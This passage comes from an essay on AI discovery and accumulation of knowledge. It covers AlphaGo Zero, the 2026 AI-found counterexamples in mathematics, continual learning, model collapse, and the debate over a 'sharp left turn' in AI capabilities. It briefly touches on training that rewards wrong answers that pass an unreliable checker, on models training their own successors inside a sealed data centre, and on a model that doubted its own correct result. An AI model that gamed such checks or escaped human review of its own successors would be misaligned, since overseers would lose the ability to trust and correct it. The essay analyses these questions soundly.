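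He is right that compressing a large body of data doesn't explain what Einstein did. But a language model can still propose strange assumptions, since a high enough temperature will produce many of them. Choosing the right one is much harder, and pure imitation helps least with that.

Kepler abandoned one theory of Mars's orbit because it missed some of Brahe's observations by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Gradient descent is at least as sensitive to small discrepancies, because it keeps adjusting the network as long as that reduces the error. But a special correction for Mars can reduce the error just as well as a new idea about orbits, and sometimes both fit the recorded observations. Someone who suspected that the correction was wrong could look for a case where the two predictions differed, and observe it. A model in pretraining can't choose what to observe,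 because it is trained on records that people happened to make.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their three modes don't include what they call skill discovery. A model trained on everything written before 1831 could average out the errors of individual chemists, learn magnetism from the people who understood it best and connect their work with someone else's. It might even suggest Faraday's answer, that a changing current in one coil produces a current in another. But at a low sampling temperature it would predict a steady effect from a steady current, because most of its training data would point that way. Nothing in its training would make Faraday's answer more likely, because no one had yet run the experiment and recorded the result.

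A model that only imitates also lacks long practice, because it never finds out how its own attempts turned out, as a violinist does by hearing each wrong note. It can learn from written accounts of other people's practice, including their mistakes and corrections, but to correct its own new mistakes it needs something like reinforcement learning.

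## What have AI systems discovered that people had not, and how?

Reinforcement learning can supply what pure imitation lacks, because the model finds out which of its own attempts worked.

### Learning from a reliable check

In a simplified round of training, a language model writes, say, 16 separate attempts at a problem, and a checker scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two are right, the average score is 0.125, so the right attempts score 0.875 above average and the wrong ones 0.125 below it. Training then makes each step of the right attempts more likely and each step of the wrong ones slightly less likely, in proportion to those differences.

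Checking whether attempts work can favor a rare method that a vote would reject. Suppose a model uses a familiar method in 99 percent of its attempts and an unusual one in the other 1 percent. The familiar method works 1 percent of the time, and the unusual one works half the time. At a low temperature, a model that only imitates would nearly always choose the familiar method. But if developers keep only the successful attempts and train the model to imitate those, the unusual method's share rises to 34 percent after one round and 96 percent after two.

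Training can reinforce an unusual method only if the model sometimes tries it. This is one reason to start from human text, since a model that began by producing random letters would almost never write a correct proof. The check also has to be reliable, because training reinforces any answer that passes, even a wrong one.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo's developers first trained a network to imitate people, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, until it could predict the human move 57 percent of the time. They then had it play against earlier versions of itself and reinforced the moves from games it won. The resulting network beat the purely imitative one in more than 80 percent of games. The full AlphaGo system, which also searched ahead during play, beat Lee Sedol four games to one.

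In the second game of that match, AlphaGo played move 37, which some commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo's own network put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. Still, the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts that people could object that AlphaGo had mostly won by applying human ideas more consistently than humans do.

AlphaGo Zero made that objection hard to maintain. It started with the rules and no human games, and it improved by repeating a loop:

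1. The network looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. At first these are practically random guesses.
2. A search runs through 1,600 simulated continuations, spending most of its effort on the promising ones. This usually produces a better choice than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
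4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses move closer to what the search chose, and its estimates closer to the actual result.
5. The better network then guides the next search.

In step 4, the network imitates its own search instead of a person. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaGo Zero without human games and trained a second network of the same design on them. The second network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in strength within a day, partly by playing less like people.

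AlphaGo Zero did share some methods with human players, though. It found many of the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and later favored variations that nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, a simple capturing pattern that beginners pick up early. So a machine can use the same method as people without having inherited it from them, because some methods are good enough that anyone who plays enough Go will find them.

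Go is unusually well suited to learning from scratch through self-play, because a computer can play millions of games quickly and the winner is always clear. Nobody has a comparable simulator for most of science, and even in mathematics, starting at random would be hopeless. The systems that made the discoveries of 2026 were language models, so they started from human work, like AlphaGo but unlike AlphaGo Zero.

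### Points one unit apart

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose reasoning model, not built for mathematics, had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems.

The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős got more pairs from the grid by using a longer distance. The number 65 equals 1² + 8² and also 4² + 7², so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of exactly √65, counting every direction. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √65 makes those distances 1. The number 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, is a sum of two squares in more ways and gives such a point 32 neighbours at a distance of √1,105.

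| Arrangement or limit | Number of pairs one unit apart |
|---|---|
| Points in a row | n − 1 |
| Simple square grid | About 2n |
| Erdős's rescaled grid | n^(1 + C/log log n), for a constant C |
| Arrangements based on the model's proof | At least n^1.014, for infinitely many n |
| Best upper limit anyone has proved | A constant times n^(4/3) |

In Erdős's construction, the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that this would be true of any arrangement. The model proved that some arrangements keep it above a fixed positive number. The model did not work out a value for this number, but the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that it can be 0.014.

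Erdős's grid corresponds to a number system called the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into two factors in this system. For example, 5 equals (2 + i)(2 − i). With more factors to combine, there are more ways to make the same distance. Erdős got more factors by using more primes. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more and more factors. The proof starts with points in a space with many dimensions and projects them onto the plane.

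In larger number systems, the points usually become too spread out, which cancels the gain. The proof needs an infinite sequence of systems in which this doesn't happen. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to get one.

Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, wrote *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the proof. They trace other ingredients to earlier work too. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument, and other researchers had already found such series with infinitely many primes splitting completely. People had also used these series to design codes and pack spheres, which are problems in many dimensions. Applying the series to points in a plane seems to be new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI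 announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new.

The conjecture stood for 80 years partly because most people believed Erdős was right and tried to prove it. Sawin adds that the natural way to generalise the grid is discouraging. If you pick one larger number system and put more and more points in it, you get exactly Erdős's result again, whichever system you picked. You get a better result only if you change the system as you add points.

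Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, says a person would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove it, believe that other number systems were worth the effort, and know enough of a specialised branch of number theory to finish. He thinks the model succeeded by combining "superhuman levels of patience" with knowledge of a vast range of techniques.

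OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's reasoning, which gives some idea of how it reached the result. The number theorist Arul Shankar reports that most of it consists of attempts to build a counterexample. The model ran quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked methodically once it found the crucial one. Shankar calls the result a very "human" proof, though an extremely ingenious one. But the mathematician Timothy Gowers raises the possibility that a lot of unwritten thinking goes on behind each step a model writes down.

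Gowers suggests judging a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to find it. He thinks a few fairly short hints would help a great deal with this one, starting with "look for a counterexample". Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the companion paper's authors had looked for a counterexample a month earlier, and spent as long on it as they spent studying the model's proof, they would have found one.

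Jacob Tsimerman's testimony is better evidence than a judgment made after reading the answer, because he had tried to disprove the conjecture before he knew it was false. He had looked at changing number systems of limited size and thought of letting the size grow, but he found the idea "very scary", and such attempts often fail. So a person had come close to the approach that worked, but didn't pursue it because it looked like too much work for too little chance of success. A model can make many more attempts that fail.

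AI systems can also work on far more problems than people can. Daniel Litt contrasts mathematicians, who choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, with AI systems, which work through whole lists of problems and solve some of them. Wood points out that a published success doesn't show how often models have produced proofs that were wrong.

This proof was correct, and its readers soon improved it. The model had used many primes and a delicate balance between two quantities, but Sawin saw that one prime was enough. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a computer-checked version that has 14,831 lines and assumes only two earlier theorems without proof.

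### The Jacobian conjecture

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to another famous conjecture. He had found the counterexample using the company's model Claude Fable 5. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, you can undo the map within a small enough region around any point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether another polynomial map must then undo it everywhere. With one variable the answer is yes, because a polynomial with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line.

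With three variables the answer is no. The counterexample sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published a computer-checked verification almost immediately, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The conjecture is therefore false in every dimension from three up, since the counterexample still works if you add variables and leave them unchanged. It remains open in two dimensions.

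Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that for polynomials of this size, 1,299 unwanted terms in the determinant must all cancel. The map consists of three polynomials, and a typical polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Trying combinations of coefficients at random would be very unlikely to work.

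Tao's explanation of the map starts with writing a cubic, such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), as a linear factor times a quadratic. There are three ways to do this, depending on which root goes into the linear factor, so multiplication sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if you start from one of these pairs and change the cubic very slightly, its roots move only slightly. Only one pair near the original then gives the new cubic, provided the root of the linear factor wasn't also a root of the quadratic. Multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally, which is the property a counterexample needs.

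The pairs also have to form an ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao imposes two conditions on them, and the resulting shape is equivalent to ordinary space, although it looks complicated and curved and is defined by a quadratic and a cubic equation. He can verify this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

Other mathematicians have found different ways to understand the map. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, describes it in terms of the tangent lines to a curve and calls the mechanism "strikingly classical". Three tangents pass through a typical point, so a map that sweeps along the tangents reaches the point three times. According to van Dobben de Bruyn (2026), in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, someone who had also used AI gave the first geometric explanation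 the day after Alpöge's announcement. Van Dobben de Bruyn worked out a more general explanation without AI.

Arno van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and wanted to know how a person might have found the example. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026), he gets essentially the same map by making the simplest choice at each step, using algebra that Keller would have recognised. But the model's map gave him a large clue about where to start, because one part of it was a product of simpler polynomials. Without that clue, he says, he would have thought this starting point too much to hope for. He has shown that the tools were available, but he hasn't shown that the model used them in this way.

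Nobody outside Anthropic could say much about how the model found the example. Alpöge had not published the details of his prompts in July, and van den Essen still found the example's origin unclear in September. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* guesses that the model combined learned intuition with a great deal of computer search. That would suit the problem, since a computer can quickly calculate each candidate's determinant and discard those that fail. Mathew told Fortune, in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), that one could check the answer but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". The map looks fairly familiar now that people have studied it, but we don't know how familiar the model's way of finding it was.

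In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the fastest possible way to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, which Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that month.

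### People learning from machines

Go players were among the first to learn from a superhuman system. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the program's own choice, simulating 58 billion positions in the process. Professional play improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared.

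Players also began to make more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became more likely to be good. The timing fits the idea that the programs freed players from tradition. But players surely learned some of these moves from the programs, since professionals study the programs closely and memorise their openings. Either way, centuries of human play had left good moves undiscovered, and people could use those moves once they had seen them.

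Chess offers a more direct test. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to ideas about how to play. They kept only the ideas that were poorly represented in human games and that another program could learn from examples.

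Four leading grandmasters then tried to find AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated these ideas. After studying its solutions to some positions, all four did better on new ones, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The size of the gain means little because there were only four players, few positions and no comparison group, and some of the gain may have come from practice with this sort of puzzle. But the result suggests that people can learn at least some of what AlphaZero had discovered and they had not.

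Schut and colleagues chose ideas because they could be taught, so their experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge could be. A program may also win by calculating more variations than anyone could follow, in which case there may be no idea to teach. Mathematics has a similar bias, because people write papers about the arguments they manage to understand.

### Familiar methods and unfamiliar ones

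The unit distance proof is the clearest case of an AI system taking familiar methods further than people had. Its ingredients were in the literature, experts recognised the style, and the model's main advantages seem to have been broad knowledge and persistence. The model connected published ideas, much as Don Swanson did when he linked fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, but it also completed the proof. The Jacobian example is weaker evidence of the same pattern, because mathematicians supplied the familiar explanation afterwards.

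AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero went further from human practice, perhaps partly because they did not start from human games. But even AlphaGo, which did, came to play moves that it gave a very low probability of being played by a human. Starting from human work seems to make familiar methods more likely without guaranteeing them. If a model is rewarded only for success, nothing in particular keeps it using the human method once it has found a better one.

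Models can also inherit human habits that hold them back. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound in the theory of the Riemann zeta function, over two sessions in which it wrote 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic (2026) reports that the model was sceptical of its own finding and needed some encouraging prompts. Anthropic suggests this was because it had learned from its training how hard open problems are and how limited AI is. These expectations resemble those of a nervous graduate student, but they give no evidence about whether the model cared how things turned out.

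Whether an AI system's methods are humanlike is a separate question from whether its motives are. AlphaGo Zero found many of the same corner sequences as people, without learning from them and without any sign of wanting what they want. The grandmasters learned ideas from a machine that had none of their ambitions, and their own reasons for wanting to win tournaments presumably stayed the same.

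## Can AI systems accumulate discoveries as a civilisation does?

Faraday built on what he learned in August 1831 for the rest of his life. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture could not do the same, because a language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. Unless OpenAI trained it further or showed it the proof, it would have had to work the proof out again in its next session. Will Sawin and other mathematicians built on the proof instead.

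Humanity got this far by keeping its discoveries and building on them, not just by making many. If AI systems can only add to a store of knowledge that people maintain, they resemble very productive contributors to our civilisation. If they can maintain and extend such a store themselves, they could go as far beyond us as we have gone beyond the Stone Age.

### Generating, selecting and building

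In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes says that open-ended progress requires generating new ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on those indefinitely. Evolution does all three, with mutations in place of ideas.

He divides selection into two kinds. One uses new evidence from outside, such as an instrument's needle jumping or a company going bankrupt. The other is internal judgement about whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with everything else one knows. Evolution has only the first kind. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would have only the second, but they would still come out knowing more mathematics. Their judgement would improve too, since people who think about mathematics for years get better at telling which ideas are worth pursuing.

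The table applies this to a scientific community, a formal proof system and a language model in ordinary use.

| | Generating ideas | Outside evidence | Internal judgement | Building on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific community | Researchers | Experiments, and inventions that work or fail | Criticism and a sense of what is plausible | Textbooks, instruments and students |
| Formal proof system | An AI model that proposes proofs | A program that checks them | Only what the model supplies | A library of proved theorems, and training on accepted proofs |
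| Language model in use | Fast and plentiful | Any tests or tools it can run | Often good, but uneven | Notes, and whatever fits in the session |

Lean, the best-known proof checker, goes through a proof line by line and rejects any step that doesn't follow. Developers can train a model on the proofs Lean accepts, and each theorem can serve as a step in later proofs, so the system can keep improving. But Lean checks only validity, so it would accept a proof that 7,001 + 1 = 7,002 as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A system that proved true statements at random could accumulate them forever without learning much that anyone wanted to know, so something other than Lean has to determine which theorems matter.

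Byrnes imagines a sceptic objecting that people don't have much internal judgement either, since fields without clear outside tests, such as moral philosophy and military strategy, have made little progress in fifty years. He sees some truth in this but thinks it goes much too far. He compares evidence to fuel and judgement to the engine and steering wheel, because someone has to decide what evidence to collect and what it means. In 1825, for example, Colladon's needle presumably jumped, but he didn't see it because he had put it in another room.

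Byrnes doesn't deny that language models have judgement, but he objects that it doesn't last. A chatbot can often judge whether an idea makes sense, and a model that reasons at length will catch some of its own mistakes, but it can make the same mistakes in its next session. When a person realises that something is wrong, they stop believing it, and the next edition of the textbook leaves it out.

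When he wrote this in early 2025, Byrnes also noted that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture on its own. That is no longer true after the discoveries of 2026. But those discoveries don't show that AI can build on its results, which was his complaint, because a model can make a great discovery in one session and keep nothing from it.

### Watching another network learn

In 2026, Byrnes made the narrower argument that a model can't acquire continual learning by imitating someone who has it. Continual learning means lasting change in what a system knows and can do as it works, with later learning building on earlier learning.

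His example starts with a deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. Suppose the program learns the game Breakout over a million updates, going from random moves to expert play. Developers train a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each move the program made along the way. They then freeze the transformer's parameters and let it play by repeatedly producing the most likely next move.

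The transformer may well be able to play Breakout like the beginner or like the expert. To copy the whole process, it would have to improve the way the original network did. That network improved because a million updates changed its parameters, but the transformer's parameters no longer change. The transformer would have to run the original network and its learning method inside its own temporary activity. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could find that learning method by searching all possible programs. Training a real transformer can only produce the transformer that best fits the moves it saw.

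Byrnes says the same about people. A model can imitate Joe today, and it can also imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory (a branch of mathematics), because plenty of people have written about it. But Byrnes doubts that a model can imitate how Joe changes during that month well enough to also imitate someone who spends years building a field that doesn't exist yet.

There is some evidence on the other side. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues trained transformers on the records of simpler programs learning various small tasks. A transformer trained this way could then improve at a new task by trial and error, even with its parameters frozen. Byrnes is sceptical of the result, though he grants that a frozen network can imitate a few learning steps. The new tasks also closely resembled the old ones. So frozen networks seem able to copy some learning, and the disagreement is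 over how much. Copying 20 years of learning seems implausible, but nobody has found the limit.

### A century in a sealed data centre

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes takes the phrase literally and imagines sealing a country of human geniuses in a data centre, with a virtual world to live in, and opening it after the equivalent of 100 years. They would have developed new sciences and schools of philosophy, and perhaps new ways of thinking about nearly everything.

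Could frozen language models do that? Byrnes suggests imagining a giant textbook for a science wildly different from anything in the training data. You put the whole textbook in front of a model and don't change its parameters. He thinks the model could not understand the science well enough to criticise it or add to it. If so, a century's worth of notes would be no use to the models that wrote them. (Over one minute, he says, future models might well keep up with the human geniuses.)

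The scenario is a hard test of internal judgement, for people as much as for machines. The geniuses couldn't do new experiments on the real world, so their mathematics would probably advance much further than their chemistry.

The answer also depends on what the machines may use. Models sealed inside a data centre could in principle collect what they had learned and use the computers there to train their successors. Byrnes accepts that such a system might be possible, but says that the learning would come from the code that changes the parameters, not from imitation. He also says that his argument doesn't show that language models can't reach superintelligence. If the argument is right, it shows that they can't get there by imitation with frozen parameters, a more modest conclusion than the image of the sealed building suggests.

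### Notes

Byrnes's readers suggested several ways to make a model's learning last, the simplest being to let it write things down. One reader pointed out that an agent with a database could record new facts indefinitely, eventually enough to fill a thousand new textbooks, and asked why that wouldn't count as continual learning.

Byrnes answers that information isn't the same as knowledge, and that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a leading expert in a field. That is surely true of a 15-year-old, but a language model starts out with expert knowledge of many fields, so it may need less practice before it can use what it reads.

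People can make surprising progress by passing on short notes. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives per game, and then edited a message for the next player. The first players won almost 20 levels on average, and each later generation won about 1.5 more than the one before.

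Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, both groups reached about the same level after about the same number of lives, so a message of a few sentences had replaced much of the personal experience a player would otherwise have needed. The typical message grew from two sentences to six. About a fifth of the editing was deletion, so players were removing bad advice as well as adding to the good. Players who did well at a game changed the message more. If one player did badly, the message usually survived and the next player's performance recovered.

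A continually updated document and eight participants supplied all three of Byrnes's ingredients. But the rules of these games fitted into six sentences, and every reader already had the concepts needed to understand them. Byrnes's imaginary textbook covers a subject whose concepts the reader lacks. Notes seem to work well when new knowledge uses mostly old ideas, as in much research, but perhaps not the most original kind.

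### Changing the parameters

A second suggestion is to store what a model has read in its parameters. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI published a method for doing this quickly. Getting a document's contents into a model normally takes many training steps. Sakana trained a separate network to process a document and produce a small set of parameter changes in one step, so that the model could then answer questions about the document without being given its text.

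Byrnes called this a cool idea but not real continual learning. He thinks the problem is failing to build new knowledge, while people who work on it tend to think it is losing track of information. His standard examples of real continual learning are how AlphaZero changed over a million games and how a person's brain changes over 20 years in a new career. A method that stores documents could become part of a system that learns this way, but someone would still have to show that the tenth document builds on what the model learned from the first nine.

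The third suggestion, which has the best record, is to train a model on its own output. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues did this with a 6-billion-parameter language model and a set of common-sense questions. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and they kept only the reasoning that led to the right answer. When the model failed, they showed it the answer and had it try to justify that answer. They trained the model on the results and repeated the process. Its score rose from 37 percent to 72.5 percent. The same model trained on the answers alone scored 60 percent.

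Here the selection relied on an answer key, as AlphaGo Zero's relied on the rules of Go. The method is much less safe when the model has to mark its own work. Repeated training can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the updates that teach a network something new damage what it learned earlier.

### When copies of copies get worse

Training a model on its own unchecked output can badly degrade what it writes. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. They gave each model a passage about medieval church architecture to continue, and by the ninth generation the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

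One reason is that rare information disappears. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 sentences mentions some unusual fact. If a model writes 1,000 sentences for its successor, there is a 37 percent chance that none will mention it. The successor then can't learn the fact, and neither can any later model that learns only from the one before. A craft with too few apprentices can lose a technique in much the same way.

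Errors also add up. Suppose a model has to learn only one number, the average height of some population, from 1,000 measurements. Its estimate will be off by a small random amount. It then generates 1,000 heights centred on that estimate, and the next model learns only from those. The second model's estimate contains the first one's error plus a new error of about the same size. The variances (average squared errors) of independent errors add, so after k generations the variance is k times that of the first model's estimate.

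Now suppose that nobody throws anything away, and each model learns from the real measurements plus everything that earlier models invented. The newest batch is then only 1/k of the data, so it moves the estimate by only 1/k of its own error. The total variance is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²

times the original. However many generations there are, this sum never reaches π²/6, or about 1.645.

| Generation | Variance if each model learns only from the last | Variance if the data accumulate |
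|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) proved that the same limit holds for linear regression, a standard statistical method. In their experiments, language models also avoided the collapse when the real data stayed in the training set. Even Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original text.

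The collapse does happen, but developers can easily avoid it by keeping their old data and checking the new. But keeping old data only prevents decline. In the height example, even after a hundred generations, the models have learned nothing about the population that wasn't in the first 1,000 measurements. For the models to make progress, someone has to measure more people or find a way to tell which of the models' inventions are right.

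### Generations of artificial learners

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, tested whether artificial agents could build on one another's work as people do. They trained small networks by reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the simplest, an agent had to guess a fixed sequence of digits, gaining a point for each right guess and losing one for each wrong one. In the second, it had to visit goals on a grid in an unknown order while seeing only the squares in front of it. In the third, it had to find a short route between cities whose positions it couldn't fully see.

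Each new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation. It saw less and less of this predecessor over time, and by the end it had to act alone. It earned rewards only for its own score, not for copying.

In one version of the experiment, the networks' parameters stayed frozen and agents passed on only what they had worked out during a session. In the other, each generation was a new network trained from scratch. Performance improved steadily in both versions, and the chains of agents did better than single agents with the same total experience. On the digit task, when each generation was a new network, agents that had learned from one earlier generation beat a single agent trained for as long as five generations.

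This is a bit surprising, because a single agent never has to relearn anything. Cook and colleagues suggest that such an agent settles too early on whatever it learned first. A newcomer can watch what its predecessor does well without getting stuck in the same habits. The researchers got a similar benefit by resetting part of a network during training, and the best results by combining these resets with learning from predecessors.

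More accurate teachers weren't always better either. While agents were first learning how to learn from others, Cook and colleagues gave them a demonstrator that knew the answer but made some mistakes. If the demonstrator was too accurate, the agents relied on it and explored too little to improve on anyone later. If it was too random, they never learned to watch others. This resembles Ma and colleagues' finding that the most successful protégés worked on topics unlike their mentor's.

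The experiment shows that a ratchet can work in machines, even ones with frozen parameters if the tasks are simple and similar enough. It doesn't show open-ended progress, because every task had a best possible answer. Selection relied on the game's score, and in the main experiments Cook and colleagues picked the best agent of each generation themselves.

### Did culture cause humanity's sudden rise?

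The largest example of accumulation is humanity's rise. Our ancestors made stone tools for more than two million years before anyone built a city, and people went from cities to Moon landings in a few thousand years. Soares and others expect AI to make a similar leap, which Soares calls the sharp left turn. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that culture explains the human leap and that AI will not make a similar one, because AI training already has the equivalent of culture.

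In his account, an animal learns a lot during its life, but nearly all of it is lost when the animal dies. The next generation inherits only genes, which differ slightly from those of the last. Once people could pass on even a small part of what they had learned, knowledge began to grow at roughly the speed of learning instead of the speed of evolution.

Pope supports this with some arithmetic. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes roughly 1.2 billion in 20 years. If one part in 10,000 of this enters the culture, each generation adds about 120,000 updates' worth of knowledge, while evolution makes one update per generation. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

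The multiplication is right, but the conclusion also requires that one brain update be worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, which seems doubtful, because a generation of selection reflects the lives and deaths of a whole population, while most half-seconds of a person's life teach them nothing that their grandparents didn't know. Here is how the answer changes with less generous assumptions.

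| Share of learning passed on | One brain update is worth one generation of selection | One brain update is worth a thousandth of that |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 times as fast | 126 times as fast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,260 times as fast | About 1.3 times as fast |

Culture still comes out ahead in every case, and history leaves little doubt that it is much faster than evolution. But 100,000 is a guess, and the calculation says nothing about how suddenly the change should come. Our species is about 300,000 years old and took up farming only about 12,000 years ago. (Henrich's model offers one explanation for the wait, since a small population can lose skills as fast as it gains them.)

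Pope argues that AI developers put most of their computing power into a single large training run, and what the network learns stays in its parameters. They don't train billions of learners, delete them all and keep only a slight adjustment to the starting point. They do start again with each new model, but each uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the old work would not help very much. So he sees no vast amount of wasted learning for a future AI to exploit.

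### What Pope's critics say

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, calls Pope's account of evolution something between speculative and wrong. Passing on what one has learned is so useful that many species were doing it long before humans. Parents teach, young animals imitate, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit also mentions mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. If animals could already pass on learning, he argues, something else must have changed. Perhaps our ancestors developed something specific, such as symbolic language, that started a new kind of search for ideas across many brains. Pope's argument only works if we understand what happened, and nobody does.

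Some of these points are weaker than they sound. Monkeys have mirror neurons but are poor imitators, and one of Kulveit's readers objected that beaver dams don't convey general knowledge about the world. Kulveit replied that symbolic language is the sort of invention that could arrive suddenly, which supports his case more than Pope's.

Pope's most telling point is that you can explain something new to a present-day language model, then open a new chat and test whether the model can still use it. Companies may train later models on some conversations, but what a model learns in one session is mostly lost when the session ends. This is rather like Pope's description of animals before culture. A model usually learns far less in a session than an animal does in a lifetime, so the waste is far smaller than a factor of a billion. But there are an enormous number of sessions, and the methods for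 making learning last are attempts to recover some of what is lost.

Byrnes objects that Pope discusses only how ideas get from one mind to another. Language models are very good at this but are not set up to select ideas in a way that accumulates, and Byrnes thinks adding such selection would matter far more than adding bandwidth. He also rejects Pope's suggestion that new data would be the main limit on an AI's progress. If Pope were right, one could measure how far an AI had gone beyond human knowledge by counting its new experiments and training runs. But this count would miss discoveries like Don Swanson's about fish oil, which drew on evidence that had been in the library for years.

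Pope accepts that AI might progress very fast in other ways, by contributing to AI research or by seeking out new training data, but he expects this to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to manage. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz questions that expectation in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*. To him, an AI that helps to train better AIs looks much like people working out how to teach their children, which is the process Pope credits for humanity's rise. Pope replied that the two cases share some causes but combine them differently. He argued that human culture suddenly began to preserve learning that had been going to waste, whereas better AI research would speed up a process that already preserves learning.

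Pope seems right that the human leap is weak evidence about when or how sharply AI will improve. That doesn't mean AI will improve slowly, and by the end of 2026 there was better evidence than Stone Age history.

### From imitation to research

In 2023 the evidence suggested that AI could pass on culture but not add to it. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik gave children, adults and five language models descriptions of everyday objects. One task was to say which objects go together, such as a compass and a ruler. Another was to solve a problem without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle by tracing the round bottom of a teapot instead of using a compass. APS reports the results in *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*.

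| | Objects that go together | A new use for an object |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 84% | 95% |
| Best model on the task | 83% | 75% |
| Worst model on the task | 59% | 8% |

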